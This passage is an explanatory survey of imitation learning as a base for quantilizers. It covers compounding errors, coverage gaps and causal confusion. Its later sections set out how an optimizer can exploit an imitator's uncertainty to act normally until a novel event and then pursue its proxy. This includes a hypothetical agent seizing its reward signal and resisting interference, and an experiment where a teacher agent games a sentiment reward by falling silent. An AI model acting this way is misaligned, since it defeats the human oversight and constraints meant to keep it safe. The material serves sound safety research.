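Small errors matter more in a long task, because one mistake can take the imitator into a situation that people would have avoided. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the classical result. If an imitator chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and the loss at each of T steps is at most 1, its total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε.

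The bound has one factor of T because the first mistake can come at any step, and another because the imitator may then go wrong at every remaining step. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 100 steps, the limit on the extra cost is 10, whereas errors that didn't lead to further errors would add only 0.1. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth, so no better bound holds for every task.

For a catastrophe that can happen only once per task, the growth is linear in T because the maximum cost doesn't increase with T. But the imitator can still have about a 10 percent chance of departing from human behavior somewhere in those 100 steps, which is enough to remove the guarantee if the quantilizer selects whole trajectories with q = 0.1.

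Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Engineers train an imitator on demonstrations, let it act, and record the situations it reaches. An expert says what they would have done in each one. The engineers add these answers to the data, retrain, and repeat. The imitator learns to recover from its own mistakes, which expert demonstrations rarely show.

With enough rounds, DAgger limits the extra cost to about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the imitator visits. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A driver who drifts slightly out of lane can steer back, so u is small. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger therefore helps least with irreversible catastrophes, which are the main concern for a quantilizer.

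A quantilizer also encounters different situations than the imitator does, because it selects high-scoring plans. The expert's corrections would need to cover those situations, and collecting these corrections means letting the quantilizer act before it is reliable.

### Does cloning have to get worse with length?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the gap between cloning and DAgger on long tasks is smaller than the quadratic result suggests. Many researchers had taken that result to mean that cloning was inherently worse. The paper studies cloning with log-loss and assumes that the imitator can learn the expert's policy. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the imitator uses the same parameters at every step, the imitator's shortfall in reward need not grow with the length of the task when the total reward has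 a fixed range, and it grows linearly when every step can earn up to 1.

The proof considers the probability that the imitator and the expert ever disagree during a trajectory, instead of adding up errors step by step. Both are in the same situations until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether one follows the expert or the imitator. The unfamiliar situations the imitator reaches afterward therefore don't add a second factor of T. Without further assumptions about the policies, no method that queries the expert can improve on this result in general.

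A quantilizer needs experts who vary their actions. Halving the error in imitating them can take four times as many demonstrations, rather than the twice as many needed for experts who don't.

The table uses the theorems to estimate roughly how many demonstrated trajectories would guarantee a given distance with 95 percent confidence. It assumes a million candidate policies, one of which matches the person exactly.

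| Total variation distance over trajectories | Person never varies | Person varies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13,000 | 340,000 |
| 0.001 | 130,000 | 34 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.3 billion | 3.4 quadrillion |

American drivers would need nearly 10,000 years to record 3.4 quadrillion nine-mile trips. An imitator may do better than these worst-case figures on an easy task, but it may also do worse. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, and probably none of them matches a person exactly.

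### When actions are continuous

Total variation distance is not useful for some physical movements. If a person always turns the wheel by exactly 10 degrees and the imitator always turns it by 10.001, they never take the same action, so the distance is 1, its maximum. The corrected bound then guarantees nothing, although the difference may be harmless. Designers have to check how far apart the movements are and whether small differences grow.

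*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's errors can become exponentially larger than its errors on the expert's data as the task gets longer. This can happen even in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially by itself. In some of these systems, it happens to every smooth imitator that always responds in the same way to the same situation. Adding the same random noise in every situation doesn't help.

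In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with its own expert, and has too little data to tell them apart. Copying the expert closely enough to fit the data makes at least one of the two systems unstable. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing led to larger errors early on, but they didn't build up, so it eventually worked better than every learned policy.

More complex imitators can avoid this result. Some use action chunking, predicting several actions at once and carrying them out before observing again. Others use a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise and can vary its randomness with the situation. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both chunking and deliberate exploration as remedies. But Simchowitz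 and colleagues show that if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from expert recordings can always avoid exponential growth in error.

Cao and Xie analyze another common approach, rounding each movement to one of a finite set of values. Errors from rounding grow only polynomially with task length if the system is stable and the rounded policy changes smoothly with the situation. Evenly spaced bins satisfy the smoothness condition more reliably than learned sets of values. Rounding also gives a quantilizer a finite list of actions with definite probabilities.

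People aren't easy to imitate even when the mathematics is favorable. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues trained diffusion policies on 90 simulated robot tasks, with 50 human demonstrations per task (*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, 2026). A person's action was easiest to predict from the robot's sensor readings ten steps earlier, probably because people react with a delay. An imitator that considers only the current readings therefore misses part of how people behave. The trained policies also showed little sign of using several distinct strategies, which would leave a quantilizer with few real alternatives.

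In *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary diffusion policy on three tasks with a real robot arm, and it succeeded 18 percent of the time. Adding a training penalty that encourages the policy to respond consistently to the same small change in similar situations raised success to 57 percent without more data.

### Training against a detector

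Adversarial imitation addresses both the direction problem and the accumulation of errors. The best-known method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes it as a game between the imitator and a second model, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the imitator's actions from the expert's. The imitator receives a reward for actions that the discriminator wrongly classifies as the expert's, and it improves by trial and error.

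Unlike a cloned policy, this imitator trains in the situations its own actions lead to, and the discriminator can penalize it for doing things that people never do. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that GAIL, unlike DAgger, doesn't require an expert to answer questions during training, but that its trial and error can be risky on physical systems.

The distance d in the guarantee also determines how accurate a discriminator can be. If half the samples come from people and half from the imitator, the best possible discriminator is right with probability (1 + d)/2. At a distance of 0.001, it is right 50.05 percent of the time. Distinguishing that from coin-flipping by accuracy alone takes about 4 million samples, and a distance of 0.001 was far too large in the catastrophe example.

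In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop game, the discriminator correctly told the imitator from the expert 55 to 60 percent of the time. If it was as accurate on fresh samples drawn equally from both, the distance between imitator and expert was at least 0.1 to 0.2. The imitator played poorly, mostly drifting toward the center of the board, even though training looked numerically stable. The expert was a trained program, so the test doesn't measure distance from people, but it does show that an imitator can play poorly even when a discriminator can barely tell it from the expert.

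Other weaknesses come from training two models against each other. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports that the discriminator's scores can be erratic, that the imitator's reward keeps changing as the discriminator learns, and that training suffers when the discriminator becomes perfect. The method also needs more demonstrations as the acceptable shortfall in reward, ε, gets smaller. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) finds that the number grows as 1/ε in deterministic systems and 1/ε² in random ones.

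One suggestion made specifically for quantilizers is to have the discriminator bet at fixed odds. It flags a set of actions, wins $1 whenever the imitator takes one of them, and loses $r whenever a person does. If no possible set gives it an expected profit, then the imitator takes no action more than r times as often as people do, which is the ratio limit that preserves the cost bound. However, the discriminator can learn to flag an action only if the imitator takes it during training, so it would probably miss one that the imitator takes once in 10 million tries.

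### How large is the gap in practice?

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) directly compares human and machine safety. People used a keyboard to control simulated robots in four tasks with safety rules, giving 40 demonstrations of each task. The learning programs could not observe the safety costs. The table gives the average safety cost per attempt, where lower is safer. The figures for the learned policies are averages over three training runs.

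| Task | People | Adversarial imitator | SafeQIL | Reward maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 0 | 44.80 | 34.22 | 49.15 |
| Circling within boundaries | 0 | 33.95 | 29.28 | 392.20 |
| Pressing buttons | 0 | 98.15 | 70.11 | 299.27 |
| Pushing an object | 0 | 87.97 | 57.20 | 245.36 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros's method, SafeQIL, also uses the task's reward, so only the adversarial imitator tests pure imitation. A designer who applied the cost bound to the human demonstrations would calculate a ceiling of zero for every q, but the imitator broke the rules on every task even before any quantilizing.

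This imitator also earned far less reward than people when pressing buttons, 0.14 compared with 14.11. Its costs varied widely between training runs, and the study didn't test ordinary behavior cloning. The method is designed for safe demonstrations, so people's zero costs may not reflect how they would behave if nobody had asked for safe examples. Even if they do, 40 attempts without a violation show only that people break the rules in less than about 7 percent of attempts, with 95 percent confidence.

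Language models also fall short of matching people. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models reproduce the distribution of answers that groups of people give across a wide range of behavioral tasks. The best model scored 40.80 out of 100. Larger models did better, so newer ones may well score higher, but giving models more computation when they answer didn't raise scores.

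Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where people differ. For a quantilizer, the loss matters more than the gain, because a quantilizer depends on the model to reproduce people's variety. The models were also especially poor at simulating specific demographic groups, so a designer who wants "careful engineers" as the base distribution can't assume that a prompt will make the model imitate them.

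Cheng, Yang and colleagues compared simulated office workers with real ones in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026). They recorded a shared office for 43 hours with 11 cameras and modeled the five people who were there most. Language models then simulated each person's working day, choosing among six activities such as using a computer, eating, and talking.

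Giving the models statistics about when people did each activity, and what they did next, brought the simulated activities closest to the real ones. But it also broke the day into too many short episodes and made each person's days too similar to one another. The simulations sometimes matched the group as a whole but got individuals wrong. For example, if one simulated worker talks too much and another too little, the office average can still be right.

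These tests cover common behavior, for which researchers have plenty of examples to compare. From 43 hours of office life, they can tell whether a model takes too many coffee breaks, but not whether it would commit fraud once in 10 million days.

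## Which situations are missing from human data, and what does an imitator do there?

Designers can compare an imitator with people only where they have records of what people did. A coverage gap is a kind of situation with few or no demonstrations.

Some situations are missing because they are rare, such as a mattress falling off a truck or a customer paying the same invoice twice in two currencies. Designers will eventually capture these if they record for long enough.

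Other situations are missing because people avoid them. A careful driver slows down before an icy bend, so ten years of recordings of that driver may not include a skid or the steering needed to recover from one.

Finally, some situations can only happen to an AI, so recording more human behavior can't supply data on them. No human trader has had to make a thousand decisions in a second, or has known that 10,000 exact copies of themselves were reading the same rumor.

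### Careful people leave few records of trouble

The situations people avoid matter most for a quantilizer, because much of the serious harm happens in them. An imitator is also likely to end up in them more often than people do, because its small errors accumulate.

Choosing safer demonstrators widens this gap, because they get into trouble less often and so provide fewer examples of getting out of it. Suppose careless drivers skid once in 1,000 trips and careful ones once in 100,000. To record 1,000 skids, designers need a million trips by careless drivers or 100 million by careful ones.

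In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined 1 percent of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. Only 3.7 percent of the recordings they examined contained a recovery, in which the operator returns the robot to an earlier, workable position.

In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how useful such records are. They trained a robot on four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes, then started it either normally or from a position where something had already gone wrong. Each figure in the table covers 80 attempts.

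| Training data | Success from a normal start | Success from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 successful robot demonstrations | 37.5% | 0% |
| The same, plus 300 recordings of people succeeding by hand | 45.0% | 0% |
| The same 50, plus 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| The same 100, plus 300 recoveries by hand, using the EgoRecovery method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Adding 300 examples of success made no difference once something had gone wrong, while adding 50 recoveries made a large one.

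Ge and colleagues staged the failures, which let them collect recoveries by hand about ten times as fast as with a robot. Hu and colleagues doubt that staged failures resemble a robot's own failures. In their method, a person takes over when the robot is about to fail, moves it back to a familiar position and completes the step. With five hours of data, their robot hung up a shirt 78.3 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for an earlier system trained on about 89 hours. The *EgoRecovery* results don't settle the disagreement, because the test failures were of the same general kinds as the staged ones.

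Some missing situations, such as a badly placed cube, are easy to stage, but nobody will stage a skid in real traffic. Simulated data can help. In *OpenLongTail* (2026), training a driving model on synthesized footage raised its average score on 53 rare events from 0.534 to 0.748, close to the 0.764 it reached with real footage from several cameras.

### Estimating how much is missing

Designers can estimate how often new situations will come up without knowing what those situations are. The method dates back to work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good–Turing estimate is:

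chance that the next situation is of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

If a million observations include 2,000 types that appear only once, the estimate is 0.2 percent.

This works because the last observation in a shuffled record is of a type not seen earlier only if that type appears exactly once in the whole record. The chance of that is 2,000 in a million.

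The estimate is unreliable for small samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with 15 answers from a language model, in which three meanings each appear only once. The estimate is 20 percent, close to the assumed true value of 21 percent, but a fourth meaning seen only once would have raised it to 27 percent.

Large samples give much more accurate estimates of missing mass. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. With a million observations, the typical error is at most about 0.08 percentage points.

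That estimate is accurate enough for a gap of 0.2 percent, but not for the rare catastrophes that concern a quantilizer's designers. A situation that arises once in 10 million times will probably be missing from a million observations. If every type of situation that does appear has come up at least twice, the estimate of the missing share is exactly zero.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If every camera image is its own type, each of the million images appears once and the estimate is 100 percent. If the only types are "junction" and "no junction", the estimate is zero. Designers have to group situations that call for the same response, and they can easily put an unfamiliar danger in a familiar group.

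The most serious problem is that the method assumes future situations come from the same distribution as past ones, but an AI's actions change which situations it encounters. The 0.2 percent estimate applies to the next situation a human driver will face. Careful drivers rarely skid, but an imitator that brakes a little late will skid more often. Quantilizing adds to the problem because a quantilizer that selects among whole plans can make new situations up to 1/q times as common as they are for the imitator. With q = 0.01, 0.2 percent could become 20 percent.

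Designers can check more directly by running the AI in a simulator or under supervision, logging the situations it reaches, and counting how many have no match in the human record. This count measures the relevant gap in the human data, but only for the version of the AI they ran.

A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new types will turn up in further observations, but Vipulanandan and colleagues note that it can become unstable when there are more new observations than old ones. For a service that handles ten times as many cases as the human record contains, the formula multiplies the number of types seen once by 10, subtracts 100 times the number seen twice, adds 1,000 times the number seen three times, and so on. With multipliers this large, small chance variations in the counts dominate the estimate.

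### Following the wrong cue

When a situation is missing from the demonstrations, an imitator may respond to something that merely accompanied the right action in the situations it saw. This is called causal confusion. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a coffee cup. If the cup always stood next to a bowl in the demonstrations, the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

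de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. But when the imitator is driving, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never start. An imitator that can't see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians and drives better.

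The experiments used simple simulated tasks, including Mountain Car, Hopper and the Atari game Pong, with computer-generated demonstrations. They compared two imitators of the same design, only one of which could see the action the demonstrator had just taken. Both predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When they acted for themselves, the imitator that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other, or failed completely. In Pong, it predicted the demonstrations better but played worse.

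They also cite earlier results from a driving simulator. An imitator that could see the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that could not, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied widely.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common form of this error, in which the imitator mostly repeats its previous action. Later work on causal confusion includes *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where people looked to teach an imitator which parts of an image matter.

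A confused imitator can score very well on held-out demonstrations, so designers can't detect the problem by testing on them. de Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any chosen subset of the cues. They then find the right subset by asking an expert about situations where the resulting policies disagree, or by letting the policies act and comparing their rewards. The second method is fine in Pong but would be dangerous on a road, because it lets wrong policies act.

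### Doing the usual thing, or something in between

An imitator may also fall back on whatever people do most often. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on images and text increasingly unlike their training data. Across eight datasets, predictions tended to move toward the single answer that would be best without seeing the input. For a classifier, that means giving each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

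This is likely because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in a network's later layers, so the output depends mostly on the network's internal constants, which encode something close to the average answer. The pattern did not hold for inputs designed to fool the network.

Rudner and colleagues found that common imitators became more certain away from the demonstrations, whereas a network that falls back on overall frequencies usually becomes less certain. Kang and colleagues did not test imitators that choose actions, and they limit their claim to high-dimensional inputs, such as images. A designer would therefore need to test which pattern a particular imitator follows.

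Suppose drivers keep the same course and speed 97 percent of the time, brake 2 percent of the time and swerve 1 percent of the time. An imitator that reverts to these frequencies in front of an unfamiliar obstacle brakes only 2 percent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 brakes at most 20 percent of the time, and one with q = 0.02 can brake every time if braking has the highest proxy score. A smaller q can therefore sometimes correct the imitator, but it makes things worse if the proxy rewards early arrival.

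Third, the imitator may blend two good responses into a bad one. Christie and colleagues describe a standard method for training an imitator that outputs one action, which minimizes the average squared difference from the demonstrated actions. If half the drivers avoid an obstacle by turning 30 degrees left and half by turning 30 degrees right, going straight has an average squared error of 900 and turning either way has an error of 1,800, so training favors driving into the obstacle. An imitator that learns a distribution of actions can keep left and right separate, but it may still switch between them halfway if it samples a new action at every moment.

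### Recent tests in driving and robotics

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models in a simulator on 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one included something the models had not trained on. The share of routes completed successfully fell by an average of 22.8 percent. One of the better models went from 78.5 to 61.1 percent.

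The four strongest models did worst on routes that required unfamiliar behavior, such as stopping for a completely blocked road. On those routes, a combined measure of driving quality and success fell by 53.6 percent on average. The models mostly kept following the lane instead of stopping. All four also hit a wall across the road, which in most tests had a picture of a road printed on it. A few human drivers might hit that wall too, but few would drive into a row of trucks.

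Some failures look like causal confusion. One model received the exact position of every object, yet its score at roadworks fell from 100 to zero when researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign, apparently because it had learned to steer around cones.

The models did much better when they had to slow down for an unfamiliar reason, such as animals in place of pedestrians. Their combined score fell by only 7.2 percent in these situations. Two of them recognized deer and zebras more reliably than pigs and crocodiles, perhaps because deer and zebras have longer legs.

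Robot models that follow written instructions have similar weaknesses. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks on which leading models succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Success rates nearly collapsed when they moved objects or changed the task. After they removed a bottle of salad dressing, a model still reached for where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" barely changed what the robot did.

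A newer model does better on the hardest of these changes. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports success rates of about 57 percent both for swapped objects and for a different task in the same scene, compared with 20.8 and 0.75 percent for an earlier model, π0.5. But the newer model did worse on the two easier kinds of change, with 73 and 60 percent compared with about 96 percent for π0.5.

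*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes robot tasks in seven ways, including the lighting, the camera position and the robot's starting position. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model's success rate fell from 96.75 percent on the original tasks to 80.03 percent across 10,030 altered versions. In *ΔWAM* (2026), another model's rate fell from 98.2 to 87.8 percent. It scored 96.2 percent when the robot started in a different position but only 60.9 percent when the camera moved. A different starting position hurt the reasoning model most, lowering its success rate by 36.5 percentage points. Designers therefore can't assume that a change one imitator tolerates is safe for another.

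Not every imitator gets worse in unfamiliar situations. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that pretrained driving policies did about as well in unseen scenes as in seen ones, while two simpler policies did much worse.

Most of these tests make modest changes to familiar scenes and measure whether the model completes the task, not how much harm it does. A robot that grasps at empty air does no harm, and a quantilizer would discard that attempt if the proxy measured success. The blocked road is more worrying, because if the imitator almost never generates stopping as an action, the quantilizer will rarely be able to select it.

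### Does "what a human would do" always have an answer?

De Haan and colleagues describe the right target for an imitator as an intervention, in which someone puts the expert in a situation, instead of waiting for it to arise, and observes the response. Designers may be unable to do this safely with a skid, but there is still a fact about what drivers would do in one.

The human response is much less clear in situations no person could be in. Suppose 10,000 copies of a trading agent read the same rumor in the same second. The table gives four ways to define the human response in this case, with invented answers.

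| Definition | How designers would find out | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What a person does with the same information on screen | Show the rumor to a trader | Sell now |
| What a person would tell the agent to do | Explain the situation, including the copies, and ask | Let one copy in 100 sell |
| What a person does in the closest human role | Study managers of very large funds | Sell slowly over a week |
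| What a person would do with the agent's abilities | No direct test exists | Unknown |

The first definition gives an accurate answer about traders, but 10,000 copies of the agent following it could crash the market. It also works badly when the agent acts at machine speed. The agent makes a thousand decisions in a second. Designers could pause a simulated market and give a human trader an hour for each decision, but a thousand decisions would then take about half a working year. The record would also show how people trade with unlimited time, which no real trader has.

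When people are asked what an agent should do in a situation missing from the data, they nearly always have an answer, and they can take into account that the agent has copies. But they may recommend something other than what they would do themselves, and nobody knows how much harm their recommendations cause until an agent has followed them.

The closest human role comes with a track record, although few people manage funds that large and the match is never exact. *EgoRecovery* shows that such a match can be partial even for simple movements. Human hands and robot grippers work differently, so Ge and colleagues transferred only the timing and size of people's corrections, and the robot learned direction and contact from its own data. When they instead added 300 human recoveries to the successful robot demonstrations, with no robot recoveries, the robot recovered from only 8.8 percent of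 failures.

The fourth definition resembles the target that Taylor and colleagues set for imitation, a trusted human with the system's capabilities and time to think. What that human would do depends on what else changes along with their abilities. A trader who suddenly had 10,000 copies of themselves might panic, while one who had lived with the copies for years would have habits that no current human has.

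Designers who don't choose a definition of the human response use a fifth one by default, which is whatever the imitator predicts. The fidelity gap is then zero by definition, and calling the base distribution "human" is no evidence that it is safe. For a trading agent, the record of large fund managers is probably the best starting point, since designers can at least check how often those managers' decisions have disrupted a market.

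## Can an optimizer exploit what the imitator does not know?

When a situation is missing from the demonstrations, what people would do in it is uncertain, so a careful imitator has to give some probability to many actions, including ones that no person would take. An optimizer can pick the highest-scoring of these actions and still count as close to the imitator.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that an optimizer can exploit what an idealized imitator does not know, and tests part of the argument on a language model. Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Marcus Hutter and Stuart Russell released it in October 2024 and published it at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. The paper concerns optimizers with a limit on their KL divergence from an imitator, but much of the argument also applies to quantilizers.

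### Bayesian imitation and description length

A Bayesian imitator assigns a weight to each model in a list of models of the demonstrator. After each recorded action, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions.

Suppose an imitator has two models of a clerk who pays invoices. In one, the clerk always phones the supplier to confirm new bank details. In the other, the clerk phones unless the invoice is for more than $1 million. The second model starts with a thousandth of the first's weight. The record contains 5,000 phone calls and no invoice over $1 million. Both models predicted every call perfectly, so the second still has a thousandth of the first's weight. The imitator therefore gives the clerk about a 1 in 1,000 chance of skipping the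 call on the first invoice over $1 million. Recording another five million calls about smaller invoices would not change that probability.

So the starting weights matter a lot, and it seems reasonable to give less weight to a model with an arbitrary exception. Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s, makes this precise. It considers every model that a computer program can express, and gives a model whose program is n bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a behavior is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, but theorists use it to represent extremely careful and open-minded reasoning.

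### The model that past data can't rule out

In the paper's setting, trusted people choose the agent's first actions, the imitator learns from those actions, and an optimizer chooses all the later ones. Designers limit the optimizer's total KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's lifetime. The people only need to reliably avoid the particular disasters the designers worry about.

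Let E be an event that has not happened before, such as the agent's first email to the White House. Theorem 1 says that once E happens, some policy has nearly the highest possible proxy utility and only a small divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove it by building that policy into the imitator's own list of models:

1. Take any model of the human, and write a new program that behaves exactly like it until E happens. From then on, the new program searches for a policy with proxy utility above some target and follows it.
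2. The new program is longer than the old one by some number of bits, Δ. The extra code has to describe E, the proxy utility and a number that sets the target, and it needs a fixed amount of code for the search.
3. The new model therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the old one.
4. Until E happens, both models give the same probability to everything in the record. No amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
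5. Every model on the list has a modified version like this. The original weights add up to 1, so the modified versions together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total.
6. When E happens, the imitator gives at least that share of its probability to the utility-seeking policy. An optimizer that follows the policy makes no sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does, so its KL divergence is at most Δ bits.

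The bound doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrators were or how long the agent runs afterward. The optimizer can also wait for E, because copying the imitator until then uses none of its allowance.

This is dangerous only if very high proxy utility is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent whose utility is its total reward. They assume it can permanently secure nearly maximal reward only by seizing control of the reward signal and keeping people from interfering. Adding up rewards takes very little code, so Δ can be small for such an agent.

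### Why more data helps so slowly

More data raises Δ only as simple events occur and stop being new. Someone's second month of life is full of events that are new and easy to describe. An adult's last month probably contains few, though simple new events never run out.

Powers of ten are an easy example. Describing one mostly takes enough bits to write its exponent. Going from a million recorded decisions to a trillion moves the next power of ten from ten million to ten trillion, which roughly doubles the exponent and adds about one bit. A million times as much data therefore only roughly halves the share of probability that the theorem guarantees to a model that changes its behavior at the next power of ten.

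Proposition 2 in the paper is stronger. The description length of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. But that event may be extremely far off, so the proposition matters less in practice than the powers of ten. Cohen and colleagues also cite self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

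Each time people carry on as normal after a new event, an imitator can rule out the models that predicted a change in behavior at that event. The models that predict a change at the next new event remain, because so far they have made the same predictions as the other remaining models.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) prove that if a Bayesian agent's hypotheses include the true model of its environment, the total probability it assigns over its lifetime to next-step events that never happen is bounded. Its doubts about the near future therefore fade. If an imitator's errors are similarly bounded, bad ones must become rare, but an optimizer that can wait for a bad error needs only one to exploit.

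### What this implies for quantilizers

Cohen and colleagues don't apply the theorem to quantilizers, but the inference is short. Suppose the imitator assigns probability s to trajectories in which the agent acts normally until a new event and then pursues proxy utility whatever the consequences, and suppose these trajectories outscore all others. A quantilizer that selects whole trajectories then chooses one of them with probability s/q if q is greater than s, and with certainty otherwise. The calculation is the same as for malicious demonstrators, even though every demonstrator here was honest.

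The table takes s to be exactly 2^(−Δ), the smallest share the theorem allows.

| Extra code (Δ) | Imitator's share | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | Quantilizer, q = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 98% | 100% |
| 20 bits | 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 40 bits | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 110 billion | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 1.1 million |

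A program that can plan almost certainly needs more than 40 bits. If it needs 800 bits (100 bytes), which is still very short, the share that the theorem alone guarantees is far too small to affect a whole-trajectory quantilizer at any q designers would use.

Exploitation of the imitator's ignorance is a serious threat to a quantilizer that selects at every step. With q = 0.1, each step can multiply a trajectory's probability by ten, which is 3.3 bits of selection. After 241 steps, the total can exceed 800 bits, and the cost bound no longer rules out an agent that always follows the utility-seeking policy.

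The theorem gives only a minimum, and a real imitator might assign inhuman behavior a much higher probability than 2^(−Δ). Designers can check for this if q is moderate. At q = 0.001, such behavior makes up more than 1 percent of the quantilizer's choices only if the imitator gives it a probability above 1 in 100,000. About 300,000 sampled trajectories with no cases would rule out a probability that high with 95 percent confidence. But the designers would have to simulate the unprecedented event and recognize the bad behavior, and it may be impossible to think of the event beforehand.

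### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for this weakness in a real imitator, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which only predicts text. Mixtral-8x7B is an openly available language model that was close to the state of the art at the time.

An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, another model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The agent started from Mixtral's probabilities for the teacher's lines and could depart from them only within a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Each conversation was 256 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of one.

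The more usual method is to apply a fixed penalty for divergence at each token, but they could not get it to work. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to do so stopped the agent from learning at all. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that a KL penalty treats the base model's probabilities as starting weights. The penalty can fail to restrain the agent because enough reward can outweigh any starting weight above zero.

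The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back, although the obvious way to make a student sound happy is to be encouraging. An empty reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and blank lines are so short that many more replies fit into 256 tokens. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. The agents with 10 nats couldn't enforce silence, but they used almost their whole budget moving toward it and partly succeeded.

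GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the agent named first. The 95 percent margins of error are at most about five percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

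More optimization made the teacher worse, even though both budgets were fairly tight. But the experiment was small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others.

### Is silence really more common in Mixtral than in people?

A bad score could have produced a silent teacher even if Mixtral imitated people perfectly. To attribute the silence to Mixtral, one has to show that it gives silence more probability than people do.

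Cohen and colleagues argue for this with a rough comparison. If an agent always does something, and its divergence from Mixtral is at most 10 nats, then Mixtral does the same thing in at least one in e¹⁰ (about 22,000) conversations. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent diverges more from people than from Mixtral.

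This is plausible but a guess, because nobody counted such conversations. The figure of 22,000 also assumes that the agent always falls silent, and the 10-nat agents did not. If an agent falls silent in only half of its conversations, a budget of 10 nats is enough even if Mixtral does so just once in two billion. For an agent that uses 20 nats and always falls silent, the figure is one in 485 million. These probabilities are so low that Mixtral may not be overestimating how often people fall silent.

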